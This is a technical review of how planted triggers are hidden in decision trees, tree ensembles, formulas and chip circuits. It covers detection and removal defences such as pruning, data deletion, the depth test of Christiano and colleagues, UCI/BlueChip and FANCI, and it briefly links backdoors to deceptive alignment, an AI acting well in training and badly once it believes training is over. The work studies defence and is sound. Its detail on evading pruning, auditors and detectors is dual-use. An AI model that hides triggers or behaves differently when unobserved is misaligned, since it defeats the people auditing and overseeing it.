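A question is coNP-complete when finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, since a program has to find a candidate rule and also show that no input violates it, which is close to what an exact search for a planted rule requires. So Huang and colleagues' broader claim, that recovering a rule from an ensemble is hard, is better supported than their own theorem. But finding the shortest rule that forces a label can be hard even in one tree, so ensembles don't fully explain the gap.

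These results describe the worst case, and several restrictions make the problem easier. If the number of trees is fixed, the first two questions take polynomial time again. An ensemble of many tiny trees is still hard to check in the worst case, so limiting the depth of each tree would make the trees look simpler without making the ensemble much easier to check.

Short triggers are also easier to find. If a trigger uses at most three features, a program can try every set of three in polynomial time. The search is still slow for MNIST, which has about 80 million such sets, each with many possible values.

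Engineers can also choose an ensemble that is easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces a restricted type called a large-spread ensemble. A program can verify in nearly linear time that small changes to a given input leave this ensemble's label for it unchanged. For ordinary ensembles, Chen and colleagues computed a guaranteed lower limit on the size of the change needed to alter the label. This took 12.6 seconds per image for a 200-tree model, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also describes exact checks of decision trees as generally possible but requiring a lot of computation. All these checks start from a known input, so they may miss a trigger that is far from any input the auditor has.

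In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that needs no recorded inputs. It divides the input space into regions at the ensemble's thresholds. It then estimates, within a stated margin of error, the number of regions where altering only chosen features could change the output by more than a set amount. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6.

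An auditor could use such a count to measure how much influence a status code has. In the vehicle's six-leaf tree, changing the code can change the action at every distance and speed. Without the branch for code 173, the code would make no difference within 5 m of an obstacle, where the vehicle would always brake. The count would show that the code has more influence than expected, but someone would still have to choose to examine the status code.

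### Removing a trigger by deleting its training data

If a trigger came from training data, deleting those data can remove it. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add or delete training examples without retraining the whole model. The program checks whether each test in each tree is still among the best choices after the change. If it isn't, the program rebuilds that part of the tree.

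They added training examples containing a trigger to a clean model, then deleted them to check that deletion removes the data's influence. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target label.

| Dataset | Clean model | After adding the data | After deleting the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
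| Covtype | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on clean data stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value. The trigger rates after deletion were all slightly higher than in the clean model, perhaps because the program keeps tests that are no longer quite the best.

As a defence, this works only for someone who knows which examples contain the trigger and has the statistics that the program saved during training. It could not undo a direct edit to a finished tree, because no training data correspond to the edit.

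### Pruning a planted rule with clean data

Huang and colleagues also tested whether routine pruning by an unsuspecting user would remove the planted rule. They used reduced-error pruning, a coverage-based method that replaces a subtree with one leaf if this does not reduce accuracy on separate clean data.

After pruning, the trigger still worked on 100% of triggered inputs for all six datasets in directly edited forests, and on between 88.6% and 100% in retrained forests. Oddly, the pruned Cod-RNA forests had 100% accuracy on clean data, up from 96.1% without pruning. Huang and colleagues do not explain this increase, but it doesn't affect the results for the other datasets.

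Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, had more success with a different kind of pruning. They trained forests of 100 trees to recognise attacks in network traffic and used the training data to plant a trigger. The trigger, a slight variation in a packet header value that normally stays constant within a connection, made the forests classify attacks as harmless every time.

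Bachl and colleagues then ran clean data through each forest and removed the least used leaves first. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On CIC-IDS-2017, the trigger still worked about 30% of the time. They attribute this to ordinary connections in which the header value also varies. CIC-IDS-2017 had 965 of those and UNSW-NB15 only seven, so clean traffic could reach some of the leaves that the trigger used. When several leaves were used equally often, removing the shallow ones first eliminated the trigger sooner.

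Huang and colleagues' editing method avoids placing the planted test at the bottom of a tree, so reduced-error pruning could remove it only together with the useful tests below it, which would lower accuracy. Deleting one unused leaf leaves those tests intact. This probably explains much of the difference between the two pruning methods' results, although the datasets and triggers also differed.

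Neither team pruned a control policy or gave an auditor a pruned copy, so any claim about those cases is an inference. In a single deployed tree, deleting unvisited leaves would probably disable the planted branch, as in the warehouse example, but reduced-error pruning might well leave it working.

In a deployed forest, removing the planted rule from only some trees could be enough to disable it. If 101 of 200 trees contain the rule and pruning removes it from two, the remaining 99 no longer guarantee a majority. But visit counts for individual trees can miss a trigger made of common values that rarely occur together. In the three-tree vehicle, ordinary driving regularly passes through 3.05 m/s, so tree B's planted leaf is visited and survives pruning, while tree A's is removed. If normal operation also occasionally produced code 173, but never at that speed, both leaves would survive and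 the trigger would still work.

The outcome is worse if the supplier prunes only the auditor's copy. With the UNSW-NB15 forest, the deployed model would let through every attack that carried the trigger, but even an auditor who knew the trigger would find that it almost never worked on the copy. Both versions would be about 99% accurate on ordinary traffic. A copy shortened by reduced-error pruning would mislead the auditor less, since it would probably still contain the planted rule, though possibly in pieces spread over a hundred trees.

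Bachl and colleagues recommend that suppliers of a tree or forest include a clean validation set so that the recipient can prune the model. The recipient would do better to collect this data independently, because a supplier who planted a trigger could add a few triggered inputs to the validation set, which would make the planted leaves look used.

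## Detecting a trigger by the depth of the leaf it reaches

Huang and colleagues started from 50 inputs that contained the trigger to recover a planted rule from a forest, and an auditor would rarely have such inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender sees one input as the model is about to act on it and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger. If the model is a small decision tree with true-or-false inputs, counting the tests on the input's path can be enough.

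### The game between attacker and defender

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a trigger while leaving its other behaviour almost intact. A planted branch is one example. Christiano and colleagues consider functions that output 0 or 1, such as "do not brake" or "brake", and define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f and a distribution D, which sets how often each input occurs.
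2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f*. It must differ from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and must accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the altered one, so guessing wins half the time. A class of functions, such as all trees with at most 1,024 leaves, is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Both f and f* must belong to the class.

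A small ε helps the defender in this game, even though it makes the change hard to find by testing. To change the output at x* and almost nowhere else, the attacker has to single out x* precisely, which takes a long path in a tree of true-or-false tests.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

The accompanying post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would only need two functions that agree on nearly every input, and could then use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing about the two functions shows which is the original.

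Even a random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Suppose each electronic lock in a class opens for exactly one code, and a code x* is picked at random. The attacker uses the lock that opens for x* as the original and a lock that opens for some other random code as the altered version. The two locks differ on only two codes. Whether the defender receives the original or the altered lock, the code that comes with it is almost always unrelated and doesn't open it, so the defender can't do better than guess. The altered lock has nothing unusual at x* because the attacker removed the original's special case there.

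The game rules this out because the attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn at random, so x* is unlikely to fall on one of f's existing special cases.

### Relearning the function from samples

One general method for a defender with unlimited computing time is to draw a small sample of inputs, label them with the function under examination and train a new function on them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the present input, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the output of the function under examination.

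This works because f and f* rarely differ. If each sample has fewer than about 1/(5ε) inputs, at least four in five samples contain no input on which the two disagree. The new functions therefore learn the original behaviour even when the defender has only f*. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The general method takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that has a fast learning algorithm.

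A policy shortened by coverage could also help detect triggers. The warehouse could keep the six-leaf tree in the vehicle, run the three-leaf tree beside it and raise an alarm whenever they disagree. If code 173 arrived with a person one metre ahead, the full tree would accelerate, the short tree would brake and the alarm would sound. It would also sound for most sensor faults, when the full tree is the right one to follow, so a person or a further rule would have to decide what the vehicle does after an alarm.

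### How the depth test works

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that requires no samples. In their Theorem 6.1, the tree has n true-or-false inputs and at most s leaves, where s grows no faster than a fixed power of n. All input combinations are equally likely, as if n coin tosses had set them. The depth of a leaf is the number of distinct inputs that the tree tests on the way to it, since a second test of the same input makes the leaf no rarer. The defender follows the input to its leaf and applies one rule:

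```
reject if  2^(−depth) ≤ δ / s
```

If ε is below δ²/s², this rule wins with probability at least 1 − δ. Applying the rule takes about as long as making one decision with the tree.

The proof in the paper's appendix first shows that random inputs seldom reach deep leaves. Each test on a path halves the share of inputs that continue, so a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. In a tree with s leaves, a random input therefore reaches a leaf at depth k or more with probability at most s · 2^−k. For 1,024 leaves and a depth of 30, this bound is 2^10 · 2^−30 = 2^−20, or just under one in a million.

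The proof then looks at the trigger x*, which reaches one leaf in f and another in f*. Consider all the inputs that reach both of these leaves. On every one of them, f gives the output it gives at x*, and so does f*. Those outputs differ, so f and f* disagree on the whole set. Belonging to the set fixes at most as many inputs as the two depths added together, which means that

```
2^−(depth of x* in f + depth of x* in f*)  ≤  share of inputs on which f and f* differ  ≤  ε
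```

The two depths must therefore add up to at least log2(1/ε).

Because x* was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed f, the first part of the proof applies to it, so x* very probably reaches a shallow leaf in f and must then reach a deep one in f*. With 1,024 leaves and ε below 2^−60, the two depths add up to more than 60. The leaf in f has a depth below 30 in all but one case in a million, so the leaf in f* is deeper than 30 and the defender rejects.

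The choice of δ sets the cut-off. The table gives the values for a tree with 1,024 leaves.

| Permitted error δ | Reject at depth | Guarantee holds if f and f* differ on fewer than | False alarms at ten decisions a second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 or more | 1 input in 105 million | one a second |
| 1% | 17 or more | 1 input in 10 billion | one every 10 seconds |
| about 1 in a million | 30 or more | 1 input in 10^18 | one every 29 hours |

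An attacker can evade a strict cut-off by planting a less specific trigger. If the planted leaf is at depth 25, at most one input in 34 million reaches it, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. A cut-off of 30 would miss it too. A cut-off of 17 would catch it, but would also make the vehicle stop every ten seconds, leaving it of little use.

Unnecessary leaves also weaken the guarantee, because the limit on ε shrinks with the square of s. If static simplification reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 256, the limit would be 16 times higher for the same δ. The defender should therefore apply exact simplification to the tree before measuring any depth.

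### A verdict on one input

The depth test needs no record of past decisions, because the defender can calculate from the path alone that a leaf at depth 30 receives about one random input in a billion. To establish the same limit with the 3/n bound, the defender would need a log of about 3.2 billion independent decisions with no visits to that leaf, which would take ten years to collect at ten decisions a second. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its output and never runs the function on any other input.

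However, the result applies only to the current input. The defender might accept a million inputs while the tree still contains a planted leaf that none of them reached. A deep leaf also doesn't prove that anyone planted it, since large trees often have deep leaves for ordinary reasons. An auditor could list every leaf beyond the cut-off, which is easy with 1,024 leaves, but the list would mix attacks with fault responses and leftovers from fitting.

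### Where depth misjudges rarity

Applied directly to the warehouse vehicle, the depth test ranks the planted leaf as the least suspicious. The vehicle's tree checks "c == 173" first, so the planted leaf is the shallowest, at depth 1, while ordinary driving passes through four checks. A defender who set a depth limit loose enough to allow ordinary driving would also allow the attack.

The theorem assumes true-or-false inputs, so the status code would have to be split into its eight binary digits. Code 173 is 10101101, and singling it out takes eight tests. The probability estimated from that depth is 1 in 256, which is correct if all codes are equally common, but in the warehouse nearly every decision has code 0. Code 201 would get the same estimate whether the distance sensor fails once a year or, because of a loose cable, every few seconds.

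The error can also make common inputs look rare. Suppose the normal code were 172, which differs from 173 only in the last binary digit, and the tree tested the digits from first to last. Every ordinary decision would then go through all eight tests and appear to be a 1-in-256 event. With a longer code, the same arrangement could put every decision past the cut-off and set off an alarm each time.

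The proof can be adapted to inputs that are true with unequal probabilities, provided they are independent. The defender then multiplies the probabilities of the test results on the path instead of counting the tests. The digits of a status code are not independent, though, because several change together when a fault occurs. The defender would also have to get the probabilities, most likely from a log.

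Numerical thresholds can also make a leaf rare without making it deeper. The tests "d ≥ 30" and "d < 30.001" confine a leaf to one fifty-thousandth of the vehicle's distance range, and more decimal places would make it rarer without adding a test. The steel-rolling program stalled because of a difference of 0.000015 mm, which counting tests would not have identified as unusual. For trees with thresholds, the defender would do better to measure the share of the declared domain that a leaf covers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast tests exist for other functions that are constant over regions of their input, but they prove the result only for true-or-false inputs.

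The guarantee would not cover the vehicle even with suitable inputs, because the vehicle's planted branch changes the action on about 0.11% of the declared domain. With ε that large, a tree with only six leaves would need a δ of about 20%, and splitting the code into digits adds more leaves. The theorem covers extremely rare triggers in trees that are small compared with the number of possible inputs.

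### Deleted branches leave no deep leaf

The proof requires only that the two depths have a large sum, so the deep leaf can be in the original. This happens when coverage-based simplification removes the vehicle's response to code 201. In a version of the original that tests binary digits, code 201 leads to a leaf at depth 8. In the shortened tree, which is the altered function, code 201 leads to an ordinary driving leaf after one or two tests, and its path looks normal.

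In the game, deletions like this rarely help the attacker, because a random trigger seldom lands on a deep leaf of the original tree. Pruning by visit count targets exactly those leaves, so the depth test does not protect against the loss of a rare safety response. The test must also run on the deployed tree, because a copy shortened by coverage no longer has the trigger's deep leaf.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly when cues suggest that training is over. Those cues depend on how the system was trained and how it reasons and are not drawn at random, so a defence that relies on random triggers may not transfer to deceptive alignment.

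### A formula in which every gate looks normal

The defender could adapt the depth test to logic formulas by rejecting any input that gives some gate a combination of values that random inputs hardly ever produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check, and Christiano and colleagues include it in their paper.

The original function of n inputs is "x_n and x_(n−1)". With four inputs, that is "x4 and x3", and the altered version is

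```
f* = (((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3
```

Multiplying this out gives "(x1 and x2 and x3) or (x4 and x3)". The altered formula differs from the original only when x1, x2 and x3 are true and x4 is false, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The table shows the trigger's path through all six gates and how often a random input gives each gate the same pair of values as the trigger does.

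| Gate | Values received on the trigger | Share of random inputs with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = x4 and x2 | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g2 = x1 or g1 | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| g3 = g2 and x2 | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| g4 = x4 and x3 | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g5 = g3 or g4 | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| g6 = g5 and x3 | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

None of these events is unusual by itself, but only one input in 16 produces all of them. The construction extends to any number of variables. With 31 variables, the two formulas differ on about one input in 2 billion, yet every gate still receives every possible pair of values with probability at least 1/8.

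A few dozen random tests would probably exercise every gate in every way and still miss the trigger. Kresse and colleagues' greedy pruning, at a threshold of 95%, would also leave the trigger in place, because each gate here outputs each value on at least an eighth of random inputs.

Multiplying out the formula exposes the trigger. With 31 inputs, one term in the result requires 30 of them to be true at once, which happens in about one random assignment in a billion. A reader or a program can spot that term, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them. The rewriting would have to be exact, because a minimiser working from a sample without the trigger could drop the 30-input term.

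Tree ensembles can also hide a trigger without a deep leaf. In the three-tree vehicle, the danger lies where two fairly common leaves overlap, so neither of the two altered trees needs a deep one. Theorem 6.1 covers a single tree, and checking depth separately in each tree would not extend it to a forest.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any fast defence exists for formulas in general. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can learn formulas from examples, so the relearning defence isn't available. Christiano and colleagues would like to find a natural class of functions that is easy to defend but hard to learn, and formulas are a candidate. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding such a class as a central theoretical challenge.

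### Circuits that no fast defender can check

In a formula, each gate's output feeds only one other gate, but a general circuit can reuse an output many times, which lets an attacker hide a trigger completely. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of polynomial size. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist, and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation does too. Such an obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that nobody can quickly tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size it started from.

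In the proof, the original circuit uses a secret key to compute outputs that look random. The altered circuit gives the opposite output at x* and matches the original everywhere else. It contains a modified key that reveals nothing about the correct output at x*, and obfuscation hides the exception. The defender sees the whole circuit and the trigger but cannot tell that the output is wrong. The general relearning method would still succeed with unlimited time, so the difficulty is computational.

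An auditor who can insist on a particular format can rule out the circuit construction by requiring one small tree over true-or-false inputs. In such a tree, any sufficiently specific trigger needs a long path, which anyone can measure. If the supplier may deliver an arbitrary program instead, the construction is possible in principle, though current obfuscators are far too slow for practical use.

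The defender in this game receives the suspicious input. Without that input, detecting a backdoor can be impossible for simpler models too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can alter certain neural networks so that no efficient test distinguishes them from clean ones, even given all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of deep networks in which even a test with unlimited time could barely tell the two apart. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a simpler trigger, a patch of fixed pixel values that forces a chosen label on every image. Deciding whether a standard type of neural network has such a patch is Σ₂ᵖ-complete,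 the same complexity that Bassan and colleagues found for the shortest label-forcing rule in a tree ensemble.

### Defences that need examples

Other defences work on models without readable paths, but unlike the depth test, they need data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a run-time check for neural networks. The defender estimates whether the network's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on a set of trusted examples, and flags the input as suspicious if it doesn't. The defender would probably also flag a rare fault response, unless the trusted set included a fault.

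In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) skip detection and try to remove a backdoor's effect using only the model's outputs. Whether this works depends on the pattern of correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. For some simple patterns, the defender can work out the right answer for an input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. A policy whose correct action changes abruptly on a single status code is unlikely to have such a pattern.

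How hard a trigger is to reconstruct also depends on how it got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. To install a trigger this way, the training procedure has to learn from those labels a rule for recognising it. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a trigger that works reliably but is too hard to reconstruct.

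Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard to recover.

For decision trees, this covers methods like Huang and colleagues' retraining, but not their direct edits, which change a finished tree without further training. It also assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers, which the warehouse auditor lacks.

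## Removing chip circuits that tests never use

Like the warehouse auditor, chip designers have long had to look for planted logic without knowing its trigger. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Its trigger might be a secret sequence of instructions or one number out of billions, so the Trojan can stay dormant through ordinary production tests (*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, 2026). *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) noted that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild, so the evidence comes from attacks that researchers built.

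That evidence concerns hardware, but the methods for finding unused logic carry over fairly well to learned policies, because a circuit and a policy tree both turn inputs into outputs through a series of tests. Methods for recovering from a wrong deletion are less transferable because they rely on a written specification of what the chip should do.

### Comparing signals during design tests

In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) considered an attacker who adds a malicious circuit to a processor design. The attacker could be a dishonest engineer or the supplier of a ready-made component. They assumed that the lead designer is honest and that the attacker cannot corrupt the final tests, which run instructions on a simulation of the chip and check the results.

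An obvious defence is to look for lines of the design's source code that no test runs. Hicks and colleagues give a small circuit that defeats it. The circuit has a normal signal called Good, a malicious one called Attack and two control bits:

```
X   = Good if Ctl0 == 0 else Attack
Y   = Good if Ctl1 == 0 else Attack
Out = X    if Ctl0 == 0 else Y
```

Out carries the Attack signal only when both control bits are 1. Tests that use only the other three combinations run every line and never produce a wrong output.

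Their alternative, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares the values of signals. It lists every pair in which one signal feeds into another, directly or through other signals. At each step of the simulated tests, it crosses off any pair whose two values differ. If a pair never differs, the logic between the two signals had no effect in any test, and a plain wire could replace it. (Where a signal passes through storage, UCI compares it with the value from the right number of clock cycles earlier.)

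| Ctl0, Ctl1 | X | Y | Out | Pairs crossed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Good | Good | Good | Attack–X, Attack–Y, Attack–Out |
| 0, 1 | Good | Attack | Good | Good–Y, Y–Out |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Good | Good | Good–X, X–Out |
| 1, 1 (not tested) | Attack | Attack | Attack | – |

Of the eight pairs, only Good–Out is left after the three tests, and the logic between those two signals is the malicious circuit.

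UCI clears logic as soon as it makes a difference during testing, on the assumption that a test would have failed if the difference had been wrong. The tests' expected results therefore matter as much as their inputs. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who slipped a false test into the suite could get a malicious circuit cleared.

Kresse and colleagues' similarity pruning relies on much the same evidence when it merges two gates that always agree on the training images. Checking for signals that always agree could also help with tree ensembles. In the three-tree vehicle, pruning by visit count can leave both planted leaves in place. The action would match tree C's vote on every logged decision, however, so UCI would flag the logic between that vote and the action. This would work less well in a typical forest, because individual trees are often outvoted on ordinary inputs.

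### Replacing suspicious logic with an exception

Hicks and colleagues' full system, BlueChip, disconnects the logic that UCI flags. One of their examples concerns the bit that records whether a processor is in supervisor mode, which gives the operating system privileges that ordinary programs lack. A malicious circuit sets this bit to 1 when it sees its trigger. In the tests the bit always came out of the circuit unchanged, so UCI flags the circuit, and BlueChip rewrites the design in three steps:

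1. It sends the result of the original logic to a backup signal.
2. It connects the incoming bit directly to the output, so the rest of the chip sees the bit unchanged.
3. It adds a circuit that compares the backup signal with the incoming bit and raises an exception if they differ.

An exception makes the processor discard its unfinished work and switch to software that reads the current instruction. The software works out the result from the processor's published instruction set, stores it and moves on to the next instruction. If the flagged logic was malicious, the attack has no effect, and if it was legitimate, the program still gets the right answer, but more slowly. Some older processors had no hardware for decimal arithmetic and similarly left the operating system to do the calculation with whole-number instructions.

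The recovery software has to run on the same chip, without the disconnected logic. In an early version, one attack's trigger was a particular value being written to memory. BlueChip blocked the write and raised an exception, but the software then tried to write the same value, which raised another exception, and the cycle repeated endlessly. Hicks and colleagues fixed such loops by having the software use different instructions to get the same result. For example, it writes a value to memory one byte at a time, or calculates "a or b" with other logical operations.

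### Attacks, false positives and running cost

Hicks and colleagues tested BlueChip on Leon3, an open-source processor, which they ran on a programmable chip with Linux. They built three attacks:

- **Privilege escalation:** a secret sequence of instructions puts an ordinary program into supervisor mode.
- **Memory redirection:** a secret sequence of bytes lets an attacker read and write any memory location.
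- **Shadow mode:** a particular value passes control to code hidden in the processor. They built the trigger for this attack but left out the hidden code.

BlueChip prevented all three attacks, and the computer kept running after two of them. In the third, the memory redirection circuit kept its internal state when the processor discarded its unfinished work, so the exception recurred every time and the program stalled, as the steel-rolling program did. An attacker who knew the trigger could still use it to stop the machine.

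The table shows how many pairs UCI still considered suspicious as they added tests.

| Attack in the design | Before testing | After Leon3's own tests | After adding certification tests | After adding five custom tests | Attack pairs among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory redirection | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Shadow mode | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

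In each design, 38 of the remaining pairs were harmless, so for two of the attacks, 38 of the 39 flagged pairs were false positives. Five well-chosen tests cut the list by about half, so it helps to aim new tests at the pairs still on it. The same approach would work for a policy. Before deleting an unvisited branch, an engineer could construct inputs that reach it and check what it does.

Ordinary programs needed some of the harmless logic, so they raised exceptions even with no attack under way, and the software handled them all correctly. In the worst case, an exception occurred every 200 milliseconds on average, according to Hicks and colleagues' shorter article from December 2010. (The original paper gives 20 milliseconds, which doesn't match its own chart.) Most of the exceptions came from a program that switched often between user and supervisor mode, and Hicks and colleagues suggest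 that the tests had exercised those switches least.

Handling the exceptions slowed programs by 0.3% on average, and the added hardware slowed them by about 1.4%. The added circuits took up less than 1% of the design on average. For the memory redirection design, they also lowered the maximum clock speed by 5%.

These are good results, but from three attacks that the defenders wrote themselves, and the analysis covered only the core of one processor.

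### Silent failure, default or alarm

Anyone who removes part of a system has to decide what happens when an input arrives that would have used it.

The system can fail silently, as the pruned trees and minimised rules in the earlier cases do, because neighbouring logic handles the input in place of the missing part. If Hicks and colleagues had put in plain wires without the comparison circuits, the attacks would still have failed, but the ordinary programs that raised exceptions would have continued with wrong values inside the processor.

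Falling back to a default action chosen in advance is safer if that action is acceptable everywhere. If the warehouse vehicle braked on every status code missing from its log, it would ignore the attacker's code 173 and still respond properly to the sensor fault, code 201. But it would also brake for harmless codes missing from the log, and sudden braking can be dangerous.

BlueChip has to keep a copy of the logic it removes so that it can raise an alarm when that logic would have acted. The vehicle's three-leaf tree would need one extra line at the top: "if c is 173 or 201, raise an alarm". This would make the policy slightly longer, but a reader would see that someone had removed logic and which inputs it concerned.

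A runtime alarm for a learned policy is useful only if a person or a fallback rule can respond in time. At one exception every 200 milliseconds, no person could review all of BlueChip's exceptions, but software can handle them because the instruction set defines the right result for every instruction. Hicks and colleagues wrote that software in about a week. Learned policies rarely have such a specification, since engineers often train a policy because nobody can write down the right action for every situation. A vehicle also keeps moving while an alarm is handled, whereas a processor can discard unfinished work and try again.

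### Estimating influence without tests

In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) built malicious circuits that passed the design tests and evaded UCI. They concluded that any similar method will have difficulty if it relies only on tests to define correct behaviour, because tests can never cover every input.

FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification, needs no tests. It works directly from the circuit's logic and estimates how much each input of a piece of logic can affect its output. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014), in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, define this influence, called the control value, as follows:

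```
control value = rows of the truth table where flipping the input changes the output
                -------------------------------------------------------------------
                                    all rows of the truth table
```

Suppose a trigger circuit outputs 1 only when 66 input bits are all 1. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other 65 are already 1, so each bit has a control value of 2^−65. The truth table has 2^66 rows, too many to list, so FANCI estimates each control value from a sample of rows. It then combines the values for all the inputs, for example by averaging them, and flags the output if the result is unusually low. It also flags outputs that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1.

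Unlike testing, FANCI can detect a time-based trigger without running the circuit until the trigger fires. If a malicious circuit activates after 2^40 clock cycles, a processor running at 100 MHz needs about three hours to reach that point, and a simulation would take much longer. FANCI can flag the circuit because its output is 1 for only one of the 2^40 possible counts.

FANCI also analyzes many gates together. In Read's formula with 31 inputs, every gate looks normal on its own, but x1's control value for the final output is only about one in a billion.

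Some triggers have a high control value, though. In the earlier rule that outputs "a and b" when t is false and the opposite when t is true, flipping t always changes the output. Its control value is therefore 1, the highest possible, and FANCI would not flag it. A single test with t true would expose the trigger if someone checked the output.

| | UCI | FANCI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Signal values during design tests | The circuit's logic |
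| Flags | Logic that had no effect in any test | Logic whose inputs rarely affect its output |
| Assumes | The tests are honest and check the results | Malicious logic is rarely active |
| Known weakness | Sturton and colleagues' circuits | Attacks that are active often |
| Published evaluation | Three attacks by its developers | A contest with outside attackers |

FANCI gives every row of the truth table equal weight, so, like the depth test, it misjudges rarity when some inputs are much more common than others. It would also give the same score to the circuits that recognise codes 173 and 201. These limitations matter less than they do for a pruning program, because FANCI only flags logic for an engineer to read, and the engineer can keep the fault response.

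### A contest to get past FANCI

FANCI's published evaluation is more demanding than UCI's. In a 2013 competition, research teams from several continents designed circuits that each contained one hidden backdoor. The teams knew how FANCI worked and could design the whole circuit around their backdoor. An undetected backdoor earned one point if it was often active and up to five if even thorough testing would miss it. FANCI's developers had about three days to analyse the entries and spent about an hour per design checking the flagged logic by hand.

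FANCI found all the stealthy backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. It detected one team's backdoor with a 66-bit trigger but missed two others from the same team. One turned on with the circuit's reset signal, and the other was active during half of every clock cycle. Waksman and colleagues had expected these misses because FANCI ignores logic that is often active, and they recommend combining it with ordinary testing.

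Detection also depended partly on manual work. FANCI flagged all three backdoors from another team, but two of them took considerable effort to track down. Some of the larger designs would have taken more than three days to analyse, so FANCI's developers completed only part of the analysis. They do not report how many harmless wires FANCI flagged across the contest, so its false positives cannot be compared with UCI's 38.

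In his doctoral thesis (2014), Waksman argues that an attacker could get past any single method, so he uses FANCI as the first of three layers. The second scrambles data inside the running chip so that any trigger that FANCI missed never arrives in the expected form. The third monitors the chip for harmful behaviour.

A supplier of a learned policy could combine FANCI with ordinary testing. FANCI's static analysis would list the branches that almost no input can reach, and testing would cover the branches that run often.

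### Detection in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (2025) covers two decades of work on finding Trojans before a chip is made, including UCI and FANCI, and describes common pitfalls that research still has to address. Many newer detectors use machine learning. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) describes models trained to spot unusual circuit behaviour that may indicate malicious changes.

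The reported success of Trojan detectors varies greatly with the test. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) presents LoRD, a method that detected and located Trojans almost perfectly in a contest's hidden test cases. But *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) found that leading detectors based on graph learning, which treat a circuit as a network of connected gates, fail on industrial-size designs. Large circuits don't fit in memory, so these detectors work on samples or separate pieces, which can cut the long path between a rare trigger and the logic it activates. Most policy trees are small enough to avoid this problem, but Li and colleagues' language-model circuits might not be.

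The same paper discusses formal verification, which proves properties of a circuit, just as the steel-rolling audit proved properties of programs. It gives strong guarantees when the specification is precise and complete, but it works poorly on large designs and can miss a Trojan that violates none of the stated properties.

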